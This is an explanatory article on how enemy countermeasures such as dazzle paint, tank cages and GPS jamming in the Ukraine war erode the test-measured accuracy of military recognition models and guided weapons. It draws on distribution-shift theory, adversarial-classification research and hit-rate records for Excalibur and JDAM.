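# How enemy adaptation makes test results for military AI go out of date

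## What a test set measures and what an enemy can change

A drone carries a model that finds army trucks in camera images, and in a test on ordinary green trucks it found nearly all of them. The enemy then paints its trucks in stripes. Russian forces in occupied Ukraine began doing this in 2026, according to *Zebra Trucks*, a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty news report. The test score still holds for green trucks, but the drone now has to find striped ones, which the test did not include.

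Armies use recognition models because drones, radars and radio receivers collect more data than people can look through. They test a model before they field it, and operators base their trust in it largely on the result. But a model that works gives the enemy a reason to change whatever the model was built to recognize. How long the test result stays useful therefore depends partly on the enemy, and explaining how requires an exact account of what the test measured.

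### Training, testing and the score

A recognition model learns from examples. People attach the correct label ("truck", "tank", "no vehicle") to each of many images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm finds its own way to connect colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. In Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues, but repainting a vehicle removes both.

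A model can memorise its training images, so its error on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, describes the usual solution. Developers train on one part of the data and hold back another, typically 10 to 20%, to choose between versions of the model. A separate evaluator then scores the finished model on a test set, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. If the developers tune the model on those examples, the examples become training data and the evaluator needs new ones.

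The test error is an estimate of the error over a whole distribution, which is every kind of input with its correct label, weighted by how often it occurs at a given time and place. The distribution for a supply road in March includes muddy trucks, trucks half hidden by trees, farm lorries and empty tarmac, in certain proportions.

The two most important measures of a detector are its detection rate and its false alarms. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real targets that the model finds. A false alarm is a detection where there is no target of the stated kind, such as a farm lorry that the model marks as an army truck. Engineers can usually improve one measure by making the other worse. The model gives each detection a confidence score, and if engineers lower the score at which it reports a target, it finds more trucks but also raises more false alarms. A detection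 rate is therefore close to meaningless without the matching false-alarm figure. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, separates detection, which locates a possible target in a large scene, from classification, which names its type. New paint on a truck can cause either to fail, so the model may miss the truck altogether or find it and classify it as civilian.

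If the model finds 900 of 1,000 test trucks, its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. With 10,000 trucks, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. But this margin covers only the chance involved in drawing trucks from one distribution. Brown and colleagues distinguish it from bias, which arises when the test examples leave out part of the real variety. Adding more examples of the same sort doesn't reduce bias. If all 10,000 trucks are green, for example, the margin is still about 0.6 points, but the detection rate may be different for trucks of other colors.

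A small experiment from the Dutch research organisation TNO illustrates how much a test score can depend on the sample. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles, cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It named the vehicle type correctly 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, which was of low quality. A tester with only one of these videos could have reported 45%, 81% or 88%, and each score would have been correct for its video. Differences this large can arise without an enemy doing anything to cause them.

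### The assumption that an adversary breaks

Anyone who uses a test score to predict performance in the field assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the test data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats this as the default in machine learning. Its example is a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door and never updates. The company can reasonably do this because next year's cats will look like this year's.

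Next year's enemy trucks may not look like the ones in the test set. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, conclude that ordinary performance testing cannot measure the security of any classifier with an opponent, from spam filters to fingerprint readers. Cross-validation, for example, is the standard way to get a reliable estimate from limited data. The developer splits a dataset into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until each part has served as the test, and averages the results. All ten parts come from the same dataset, so the average describes performance on data like that dataset. If the dataset has no striped trucks, none of the parts will have one, however the data is shuffled. An intelligent adversary who adapts makes the problem nonstationary, meaning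 that the distribution of the data keeps changing, and the developer cannot know beforehand how many attacks will come or of what kind.

They back this up with simulated attacks. For spam, they took 20,000 emails in order of arrival, trained filters on the first half and tested them on the second. They compared eight filters, combining two types of simple classifier with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight did about equally well on the ordinary test. Then they altered the spam in the test by inserting words typical of legitimate mail and disguising words typical of spam, choosing the words each filter weighted most heavily. Once they had changed 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, all the spam passed as legitimate. One filter held up clearly better than the rest as the number of changed words grew, a difference that had not appeared in the ordinary test.

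Their identity check, which combined face and fingerprint, did no better. At a setting that should have let in one impostor in 1,000, an impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time.

These are worst cases. The simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter, and Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming flawless fake fingerprints may be too pessimistic. Soldiers who only see which of their trucks get hit know far less about the model that found them. But the argument about cross-validation holds however large the drop is, as long as an adversary can produce inputs that the dataset lacks.

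They propose a what-if test instead. The designer writes down what the adversary wants, knows and can change, produces altered examples to match, and scores the model on those. This is clearly better than nothing, but the result covers only the attacks that somebody thought of.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it meets in use. Some notation helps to sort such shifts. Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for its correct label. The distribution is then the joint probability P(x, y), which one can take apart in two ways:

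P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y) is how common each class is. P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(x | y) is how appearance varies within a class. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks students' progress, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes while the factor paired with it stays fixed, and the same classification applies to vehicles.

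**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Painting stripes on a truck, for example, produces images unlike those in the training set, but the right answer is still "truck", as a person can easily tell. The model learned P(y | x) only from its training images, so its output for striped vehicles is more or less a guess. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that such paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". Neither Humphreys nor De Cubber gave a measured drop in detection rate, and public figures of that kind for fielded models are rare.

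The textbook correction for covariate shift is to reweight the old training examples. Each example gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of such an image now and q(x) is its probability when the engineers collected the data. This can work if the enemy only drives more muddy trucks than before, because the old data contain some muddy trucks. But q(x) is zero for striped trucks, so there are no old examples to reweight and the engineers need new images.

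**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, meaning that the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same. The model's detection rate for each class stays the same, but the share of its detections that are correct can change. Suppose a hypothetical model flags 90% of army trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road with 500 army trucks among 1,000, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If the enemy then moves most of its supplies to rail, leaving 50 army trucks among 1,000, the model raises 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones. More than half of its flags are now on civilian trucks, although neither the model nor the look of any truck has changed.

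If label shift is the only change, an analyst can spot it without checking any trucks. When the share of army trucks is p, the model flags 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) of the traffic. On the second road it flags 9.25%, which gives the correct answer, p = 5%. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the same calculation for any number of classes, provided no new class has appeared. But suppose half the trucks belong to the army and paint has cut the detection rate from 90% to 40%. The model then flags 22.5% of the traffic and the formula gives a share of about 21%, so the analyst would mistake the drop in detection for a drop in the share of army trucks.

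**Concept shift**, or concept drift, is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, the enemy might start carrying soldiers in white civilian vans. The vans look the same as before and about as many of them are on the road, but the right label for some of them is now "troop carrier". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what the model is trained to estimate.

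It is also the one change that nobody can detect from the images alone. The textbook chapter gives an extreme case in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, with no change in the pictures. Someone has to learn what the vans now carry from another source, perhaps an observer who sees soldiers climb out. Even then, a new label may not help much. If one van in ten carries soldiers and looks the same as the others from the outside, a model that marks every van as a troop carrier is wrong nine times out of ten. De Cubber's own example was that a model trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. The roads that Ukrainian drones attack carry both civilian and military traffic.

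Real changes do not always fit one of these categories. If the label is "truck", adding stripes is covariate shift. If the label is "army" or "civilian" and only the army trucks get stripes, the paint changes P(x | army), and neither covariate nor label shift describes that well. Biggio and colleagues model P(x | class) directly. They divide each class into examples the adversary has altered and examples it has left alone, and assume that the unaltered ones keep their old distribution. Under that assumption, an old test set still measures performance on vehicles that nobody has modified. How useful that measurement is depends on the variant share, the fraction of enemy targets that carry a given modification at a given time.

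### Weather, terrain and single images

Data distributions also shift without any enemy, sometimes substantially. Networks that recognise vehicles in radar images score about 99% under standard test conditions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), researchers removed the vehicle from the images in a newer benchmark, and a network still scored 63.3% because it had learned from the ground around the vehicle. That benchmark also tests a change of scene, with simple surroundings in training and cluttered ones in the test. Accuracy on this test is very low, and it rises by 8 points when the background is removed.

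Changes in season and place similarly degrade camera models. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on civilian images and ran them on 3,316 video frames from a French military site and from snowy Norway. The best reached 29.3% average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed targets and false alarms over all thresholds. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised that detector's score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8% but lowered its score on ground views from 29.7 to 21.9%. Part of the shortfall has little bearing on combat use, because some detectors lost points for leaving the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank.

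Snow, however, does not depend on which model an army has fielded, so a tester can collect winter images this year and expect them to be useful next winter. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, name three features that distinguish adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed model, and it is meant to defeat that model. The second feature matters most for testing. An enemy is likely to respond to a detector that relies on green paint by repainting, and to one that relies on outlines by using nets and screens, so the choice of model partly determines what data it will meet later. No test done before a model is fielded can include the enemy's reaction to its fielding. Banks face a similar problem in peaceful form. In the textbook chapter's example, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay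 their loans and starts to approve people by their footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, although none has become more creditworthy.

The other two features fit war only loosely. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, which changes the background but not the real aircraft. And an army may change its vehicles simply because it has lost the old ones, and still make an enemy's recognition model less accurate.

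Enemy adaptation also differs from an adversarial example, in which an attacker computes a small change to one input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues recommend separate tests for the two. For single inputs, the evaluator increases the disturbance step by step and records how fast the error grows. For shifts, the evaluator needs whole datasets that differ more and more from the original, such as data from a new sensor or a new threat. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Altering one image hardly changes P(x, y), because the rest of the enemy's force stays the same. But if the enemy prints the computed pattern on every truck, the evaluator should treat it as a shift, like any other change of paint.

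## How an enemy answers a new weapon, and how long it takes

The adaptation cycle is the time from the fielding of a weapon or countermeasure to the other side's effective answer. A countermeasure is any change an enemy makes to reduce the effect of a weapon or sensor, such as printing a pattern on every truck. Before an army does that, it has to notice that it is losing more trucks than usual and form some idea of why. An army can test a recognition model much as it tests an engine if the cycle lasts three years, but if it lasts three weeks, the enemy may have changed before the testers finish writing up their results.

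### From the first losses to a common answer

An enemy can be slow to notice a new weapon. Suppose a supply battalion loses an average of four trucks a week to mines, artillery and drones. Chance will produce six or more losses in about one week out of five, so the battalion could easily overlook a new drone that adds two losses a week. If the drone adds eight, the battalion will notice at once, because chance would produce twelve or more losses in less than one week in a thousand. An army can also learn about a weapon from its opponent's publicity. According to Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, Russian forces assessed Ukraine's new interceptor drones from videos on social media.

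Next someone has to work out the cause. Wreckage is good evidence, since a drone that comes down in one piece may still hold its camera, processor and model. Radio signals also help. Electronic warfare units use radio and radar signals to jam, deceive and locate an enemy. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) describes how these units record the waveforms of enemy equipment to find out how to disrupt it. They sometimes jam a system just to see how it reacts, because jamming makes some radios switch to a fallback mode that is otherwise hidden.

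Soldiers who have no wreckage to examine have to infer what a recognition model looks for from which of their trucks get hit. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a classifier perfectly, and they show how to reverse-engineer a simple spam filter well enough to attack it. A spammer can try thousands of messages, but a soldier who guesses wrong may lose a truck. Even a wrong guess can make a test go out of date, because an army that mistakenly blames its green paint will repaint its trucks, and they will no longer look like the ones in the model's test set.

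The first answer is usually something a unit can make or do itself. Russian drone crews flew higher to avoid interceptors, painted their drones to make them harder to spot, and learned to detect and dodge interceptors. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), by a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports that most Ukrainian drone units have their own repair shops and stocks of parts, and that the people who fly the drones also modify them. When a change works, other units hear of it through friends, messaging apps and volunteers, often before any headquarters does. Russia relies more on the state to choose a design and produce it in quantity. A Ukrainian modification is therefore likely to appear early and in many versions, and a Russian one later but on more vehicles at once.

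Then the first side responds, and the cycle starts again. David Axe, a war correspondent, described one full cycle for CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Most of Ukraine's small drones carried daylight cameras, so from October 2025 Russian units waited for thick fog before advancing in armoured vehicles. In early November they broke through the lines around Pokrovsk. Ukraine then put thermal cameras, which detect heat, on a large share of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the year.

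Axe describes a cycle of "just a few weeks", but by his dates about two months passed between the first attacks in fog and the peak in Russian gains. The dates also don't prove that the cameras stopped the advance. Changing weather or tired troops could have stopped it, and Axe doesn't say how many drones had thermal cameras in any given week.

### Why success shortens the cycle

A weapon that works well is easier to notice, as the truck example shows, and the enemy gains more by stopping it. It also tends to become the weapon its owner uses most. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, argues that Ukraine relied on drones because it was short of infantry and other weapons, and that this gave the Russians a simpler problem to solve. They copied Ukrainian drone tactics and used their own drones to find Ukrainian drone pilots, radars and electronic warfare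 posts, which they then shelled and bombed. They wanted to push the pilots back from the front so that Ukrainian drones could not reach as far.

Attacks on drone pilots don't affect how well a recognition model works. The army may destroy fewer trucks because fewer drones reach them, while the model still detects the trucks in its images at the same rate as in the test. An analyst who knows only that strikes have fallen can't tell whether the enemy is attacking pilots or has changed how its trucks look.

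In either case the enemy looks for the part that is easiest to disturb. For a weapon that steers by GPS, this is usually the satellite signal, which travels some 20,000 kilometres and arrives very weak. *Jamming JDAM*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes a Russian truck-mounted jammer, the Zhitel, that transmits up to 10 kilowatts and has a range of up to 30 kilometres. But Ukrainian direction finders can locate a jammer by its strong signal, which can also drown out Russian radios and Russia's own satellite navigation.

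### The cycle as a game

Computer scientists have modelled this kind of contest since at least 2004, mostly with spam in mind. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats it as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and gives the camouflage of targets against aerial surveillance as one example. The classifier adds up evidence from separate features, such as the words in an email, and flags the email if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. It changes only features that the classifier measures, and prefers those that carry a lot of weight and are easy to change. It makes the changes only if the gain from getting through outweighs the effort.

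The same rule works for trucks. In the following example all the numbers are invented. An enemy should paint stripes on a truck if

a × k × V × (d₀ − d₁) × T > C

Here, a is the chance that a drone running the model flies over the truck in a given week, and k is the chance that the drone destroys a truck it has detected. V is the value of the truck and its load. The model's detection rate is d₀ for green trucks and d₁ for striped ones. T is the number of weeks the enemy expects the stripes to work, and C is the cost of painting, including the time off the road. The left side is the expected loss the stripes avoid.

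Let a be 10%, k 50% and V $60,000. If the model finds 90% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones, the enemy expects to lose $2,700 a week per green truck and $1,200 per striped truck, so stripes save $1,500 a week per truck. Suppose painting a truck costs $3,000. If the enemy expects the stripes to work for four weeks, it expects to avoid $6,000 in losses and should paint the truck. If it expects the other side to retrain the model within a week, it expects to avoid only $1,500 and should leave the truck green.

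A worse model might find only 60% of green trucks and the same 40% of striped ones. Stripes would then save the enemy $600 a week, or $2,400 over four weeks, which is less than the paint costs. The enemy would leave its trucks green and the worse model would keep finding 60% of them, while the better model would soon find only 40% because the enemy would repaint. With these numbers, the enemy repaints if a model finds more than 65% of green trucks. The better model still finds more trucks for the first few weeks, and a model that also recognised striped trucks would beat both. But a test on green trucks ranks the two models in the wrong order for most of their time in service.

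Trucks also differ in how exposed they are. Suppose 30% of them work near the front, where a is 10%, and the rest work in the rear, where it is 1%. In the rear, stripes save only $600 over four weeks, so the enemy paints only the trucks near the front. The variant share is then 30% across the army. But the drones fly mostly near the front, so about 81% of the trucks they fly over have stripes, and the better model finds about 49% of the trucks it passes over. An analyst who counted stripes in satellite pictures of the whole fleet would expect the model to find 75%.

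In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) generalize the choice between two such models as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant sees it and changes its input whenever the change costs less than acceptance is worth, as the loan applicants did when they started wearing Oxford shoes. The Jury should therefore choose the classifier that is most accurate after the Contestant has changed its input. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal classifier for some kinds of cost, but prove that for costs in general even finding a nearly optimal one is computationally intractable. On real review spam from a Brazilian website, with the spammers' reactions simulated, their method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little.

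Armies do not publish their models, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the assumption that the Contestant knows the classifier. The Contestant instead has to estimate it from data, much as an enemy would have to estimate it from strikes. Secrecy may still delay adaptation, and a delay is more useful to an army than to a school.

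Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask what happens if a model's owner keeps retraining it. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from fielding a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its error on D(θ) instead of on old data. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from fielding it produces the same model. The 60% model is not stable. The enemy leaves its fleet green when that model is fielded, so an engineer who retrained on fresh pictures would get the 90% model, and the enemy would then start painting.

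Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under two conditions. The measure of error must be smooth and strongly convex, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. The truck game breaks the second condition, because the enemy leaves its whole front-line fleet green if the model finds 64% of green trucks but paints all of it if the model finds 66%. In a real army the change would be more gradual, since commanders differ in what they know and can afford.

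They also assume that fielding the same model at two different times produces the same distribution both times. But an enemy remembers, so if an army withdraws a model and brings it back six months later, the model will probably meet the stripes it provoked the first time. None of these models gives the length of a cycle in weeks, so that has to come from actual wars.

### Estimates of the length

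Samuel Bendett, who studies drones at the research organisation CNA, concluded in summer 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and drone defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a Ukrainian-American war correspondent, said at about the same time that a cycle typically takes a few months and sometimes only a few weeks, for instance when the Russians experiment with radio frequencies to escape jamming. Axe quotes both in his CEPA article. Both men follow the war closely, but neither estimate comes with a list of cases that others could check.

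The lowest well-known figure is older and comes from written testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, wrote that a new weapon in Ukraine has only about two weeks of peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. He also wrote that radios last about three months before their users have to reprogram or replace them. At the hearing on the same day, he said that radios last about three weeks, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024). One of the two radio figures may be a slip, but it is unclear from the documents which.

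The New York Times later quoted Patt's figures of two weeks and three months, and the Kyiv Post repeated them from the Times, so the numbers appear in several places but come from one source. Patt credits his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling of RUSI.

Estimates from 2026 cover a similar range. Zagorodnyuk describes innovation cycles of months, weeks and in some cases days, again without listing any. Axe says things move 12 times faster in Ukraine than in a US development cycle of three or four years. That works out at three to four months, longer than the few weeks he cites elsewhere in the same article.

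These estimates differ partly because they measure different events. A crew can change a frequency in days. Patt's two weeks end when countermeasures emerge, which is closer to a first sighting than to an answer that works along the whole front. Bendett's range covers developing new equipment but not getting it to most units. The adaptation cycle as defined above ends only with an effective answer, so it should usually be longer than any of these. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2024 that they expected the weapons that worked then to become much less effective within a year.

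A fall in reported strikes is also poor evidence that an enemy has found an effective answer to a weapon. European Security & Defence's *The Search for Game-Changers in Ukraine* (2022) reports that strikes attributed to Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone, dropped sharply in the fifth week of the Russian invasion, and takes this as a sign that Russia had shot most of them down. That may well be right, but the number of drones left is not evidence of how well they could hit their targets.

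### The Excalibur shell

Measured hit rates are better evidence than general estimates. The most quoted figure is for Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a target. Patt says in his written statement that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after six weeks. Other accounts also report a sharp drop but differ on how long it took.

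| Account | Early hit rate | Late hit rate | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% at first use | 6% | 6 weeks |
| Patt, speaking to the House Armed Services Committee | 70% | 6% | "a few months" |
| Watling and Sylvia | 70% at first use | 6% by August 2023 | No length given |
| Ukrainian assessments, in The Washington Post | Above 50% in early 2023 | Below 10% | Several months |
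| The New York Times, in the Kyiv Post | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | 7 months |

Patt's figure of six weeks from first use is almost certainly too short. Ukrainian gunners had been firing Excalibur since early in the war, but *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, dates the first failures to March 2023, when shells began to miss or drop out of the sky. Weeks then went by without a confirmed hit. Watling, whom Patt names as his source, gives the same 70% and 6% in his own paper with Sylvia but does not mention six weeks.

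The six-week figure could still be true of each front separately. The New York Times numbers come from nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts, around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. If Russian jammers had reached one front in March, another in May and the last in July, and the hit rate on each had fallen from 55% to 6% in six weeks, the average over all three would have fallen from March until the middle of August, although no crew saw more than six weeks of decline. This is a guess, because nobody has published the figures by front. It would fit what one artillery commander told the newspaper, that his unit had given up on the shell in early 2023, while crews elsewhere were still hitting with about half of theirs.

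There are other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. The Ukrainian analysts warned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that nobody observed where many of them landed. If they had observed only 50 shells in August, 6% would mean three hits, with a margin of error of nearly seven points, which is still far below 55%. The reported costs are less consistent with the hit rates. A successful strike supposedly cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, when at worst one shell in 19 hit. Those figures imply a price per shell of $165,000 in January but $100,000 in August.

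The Kyiv Post adds that no account explains what counted as a hit, and that some misses may have come from wrong coordinates, wrong target heights or crews who skipped steps in programming the shell. Watling and Sylvia also blame wrong coordinates for most of the early misses. Such mistakes can explain why 30% of the shells missed at the start, but they are unlikely to explain the hit rate's later fall to 6% unless crews became far more careless within months. The timing of the fall also suggests jamming. The evidence that Excalibur lost most of its accuracy within months is therefore good, although most of it probably comes from a few Ukrainian documents and Watling's contacts.

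### Bombs that recovered, and weapons that held up

Excalibur did not recover. Ukrainian crews stopped using it and the United States stopped sending it. The JDAM-ER did better, with a hit rate above 60% for much of 2023. It is a kit with GPS and fins that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one with a range of up to 80 kilometres. Ukraine first dropped bombs fitted with it in February 2023. According to assessments obtained by The Washington Post, they surprised the Russians, but the hit rate fell within weeks because the kits could not resist jamming. Bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer and the US government supplied improved kits in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

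Russia needed a few weeks to find its first answer, the Americans had theirs about three months after the bomb was first used, and the next Russian answer took effect within about two months. The yearly figure does not show these changes, and an army that had measured the hit rate only once, in June, might have got a good result that was out of date by July.

The misses are larger than one might expect from jamming alone. A JDAM also carries an inertial system, which tracks the bomb's motion without any outside signal, and the US Air Force says half of the bombs should land within 30 metres of the target even without GPS. But this applies only to falls of up to 100 seconds that follow a good GPS fix from the aircraft. A bomb that glides for 80 kilometres is in the air for much longer, and it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-built jets could provide such a good fix. RUSI also quotes an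 electronic warfare expert who thinks Russia could send the bomb a false signal, which might lead it further astray than no signal.

Some weapons kept working despite jamming. The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time, but Ukraine received its first ones in November 2023 and its analysts finished their reports in April 2024, so this figure covers five months at most. The British Storm Shadow missile suffers less from jamming because it has two other ways to navigate, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Rockets from HIMARS, an American launcher, struck depots and command posts with great success in the first year of the war. One senior Ukrainian official said jamming then made them "completely ineffective", although Kyiv still counts them as effective, with misses of 15 metres or more.

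These cases weaken the claim that a new weapon lasts two weeks. People retell stories about weapons that stopped working more often than stories about weapons that kept working, so an average based on those stories will be too short. The people who supply the figures also have their own motives. Ukrainian officials spoke to The Washington Post because they wanted the Americans to fix the weapons. In March 2023, when the JDAM hit rate was probably already falling, a Ukrainian air force spokesperson publicly praised the bomb's accuracy and asked for more.

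### From guided shells to recognition models

None of these weapons is a learned model. A jammed shell loses the signal it steers by, whereas a recognition model that meets a striped truck still gets a clear picture but may misread it. Engineers can fix a model by retraining it on new pictures, though that takes time, while a GPS receiver may need new hardware. Excalibur and JDAM are still relevant to AI because they show how soon the Russian army noticed an effective weapon and responded to it.

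An enemy's answer to a recognition model probably won't spread at the same speed as its answer to a GPS shell. One jammer protects everything within its range, including vehicles whose crews have never heard of the weapon. Paint protects only the truck it is on, so an army with 10,000 trucks has to paint every one. Based on this difference alone, a recognition model should lose accuracy more slowly than a GPS shell. But paint could also spread quickly because it is cheap, any unit can apply it, and it doesn't give away its user's position as a jammer does.

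A photograph of one striped truck shows that the enemy has started painting its trucks, but not how many it has painted. Suppose a model finds 90% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones. If 2% of the trucks it meets have stripes, it finds 89% overall, a drop that no one would notice in the field. If half of them do, it finds 65%. Claims that Russia or Ukraine adapts "within weeks" often rest on the date when someone first saw a new device, which doesn't show how widely the device was used.

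A hit rate over many shots reflects how far a countermeasure has spread, so the Excalibur figures are more useful than most despite their faults. The first reported failures came in March 2023, and the 6% hit rate came about five months later, in August. Few public figures of either kind exist for recognition models in the field.

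## Changes to how vehicles look

Military vehicles in Ukraine look quite different from those that crossed the border in February 2022. Crews have covered them in logs, cages, sheet metal, nets and paint, mostly to survive explosions. Few of the changes were a response to recognition models. But a model that finds tanks in camera images relies only on their appearance, so a roof cage can make its test score outdated just as paint can.

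### From log armour to striped paint

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), an article for the military news site The War Zone, describes most of the changes in this table.

| Change | When | Purpose | What differs in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on trucks | Early in the invasion; one photo dates from 2023 | Makeshift armour | Texture and outline of the sides |
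| Roof cages on tanks | On some Russian tanks before February 2022, more elaborate since | Set off a warhead before it reaches the armour | Height, and new edges above the turret |
| Tyres on parked bombers | August 2023 | Confuse weapons that match images | Wings and fuselage as they look from above |
| Sheet-metal shells ("turtle tanks") | Spring 2024 | Keep small drones away from the tank | Shell hides the turret and changes the proportions |
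| Nets and spikes | Over the course of the war, on both sides | Catch drones or set them off early | Many fine edges and a blurred outline |
| Striped and swirling paint on trucks | Late May 2026 | Confuse recognition models | Texture, and strong edges inside the outline |

Russia apparently meant only the tyres and the paint to confuse machines, along with some unusual shading that broke up the outlines of its warships in Crimea. The repainting rule from the truck game depends on how many trucks the model finds, so it doesn't apply to the other changes. Crews build cages to protect tanks from drones, and people steer most of those drones, so cages would have spread even if nobody had fielded a recognition model.

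Cages are easier to prepare for than paint designed to fool a particular model, because a tester can photograph caged tanks before the model goes into service. But there are many versions to photograph, since a crew that can fit or leave off a cage, a shell, nets and spikes has 16 possible combinations. Crews also build much of this equipment by hand, so two tanks with the same combination can still look different.

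A satellite photo from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone suggested at the time that Russia wanted to confuse missiles and drones that compare the view from their camera with a stored picture of the target. In a discussion of AI models and data in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

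Newdick takes this as confirmation of The War Zone's guess. The account of how such pictures affect models comes from a knowledgeable person, but it includes no detection rate or model name. It also isn't evidence that the tyres saved any aircraft, since a weapon that flies to stored coordinates, for example, would hit a parked bomber with or without them.

Russian crews often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage structures to their tanks, so a model trained on older data may not recognise a tank as a tank, according to a CEPA article about Ukraine's collection of labelled battlefield images. One of the article's sources is Ruslan Prylypko, who heads command and control information systems at Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones. He illustrates what a model needs with the example of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. A company that wants to intercept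 Shaheds needs thousands of pictures of them from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches.

By the same logic, thousands of pictures of bare tanks won't teach a model what a cage looks like. The point is very plausible, but the article gives no figures for how many caged tanks an older model misses. The article is also about Ukraine's offer to let foreign companies train on its images, which is more attractive if older data are out of date.

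### Outline, texture and proportions

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The early layers of the network respond to edges and sharp changes of colour. Later layers combine these into textures and small parts, such as a wheel, and the last layers respond to arrangements of parts, such as a long barrel on a low, wide hull. YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, divides the image into cells and proposes several boxes for each cell, with a confidence score for each class of object. Because the network learns visual features through training, engineers often can't tell how much a model relies on a truck's outline and how much on its green paint.

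A vehicle's outline is the edge between it and the background. A net blurs this edge, and a cage adds new edges above the turret. A turtle tank's shell hides the turret, giving the vehicle roughly the proportions of a shed. Stripes don't change the outline, but they add strong edges inside it that can stand out more than the outline of a dark green truck against dark green woods.

A much simplified detector shows what happens to the confidence. Each cue adds to or subtracts from a total z, and the confidence is

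c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, let z start at −2, and let a green truck's outline add 2, its proportions 1.5 and its texture 1. Then z is 2.5 and the confidence is 92%. Now suppose stripes cut the contribution of the outline to 0.5 and turn that of the texture into −0.5. The proportions still add 1.5, but z falls to −0.5 and the confidence to 38%. If the engineers have set the model to report anything above 50%, it no longer reports the truck.

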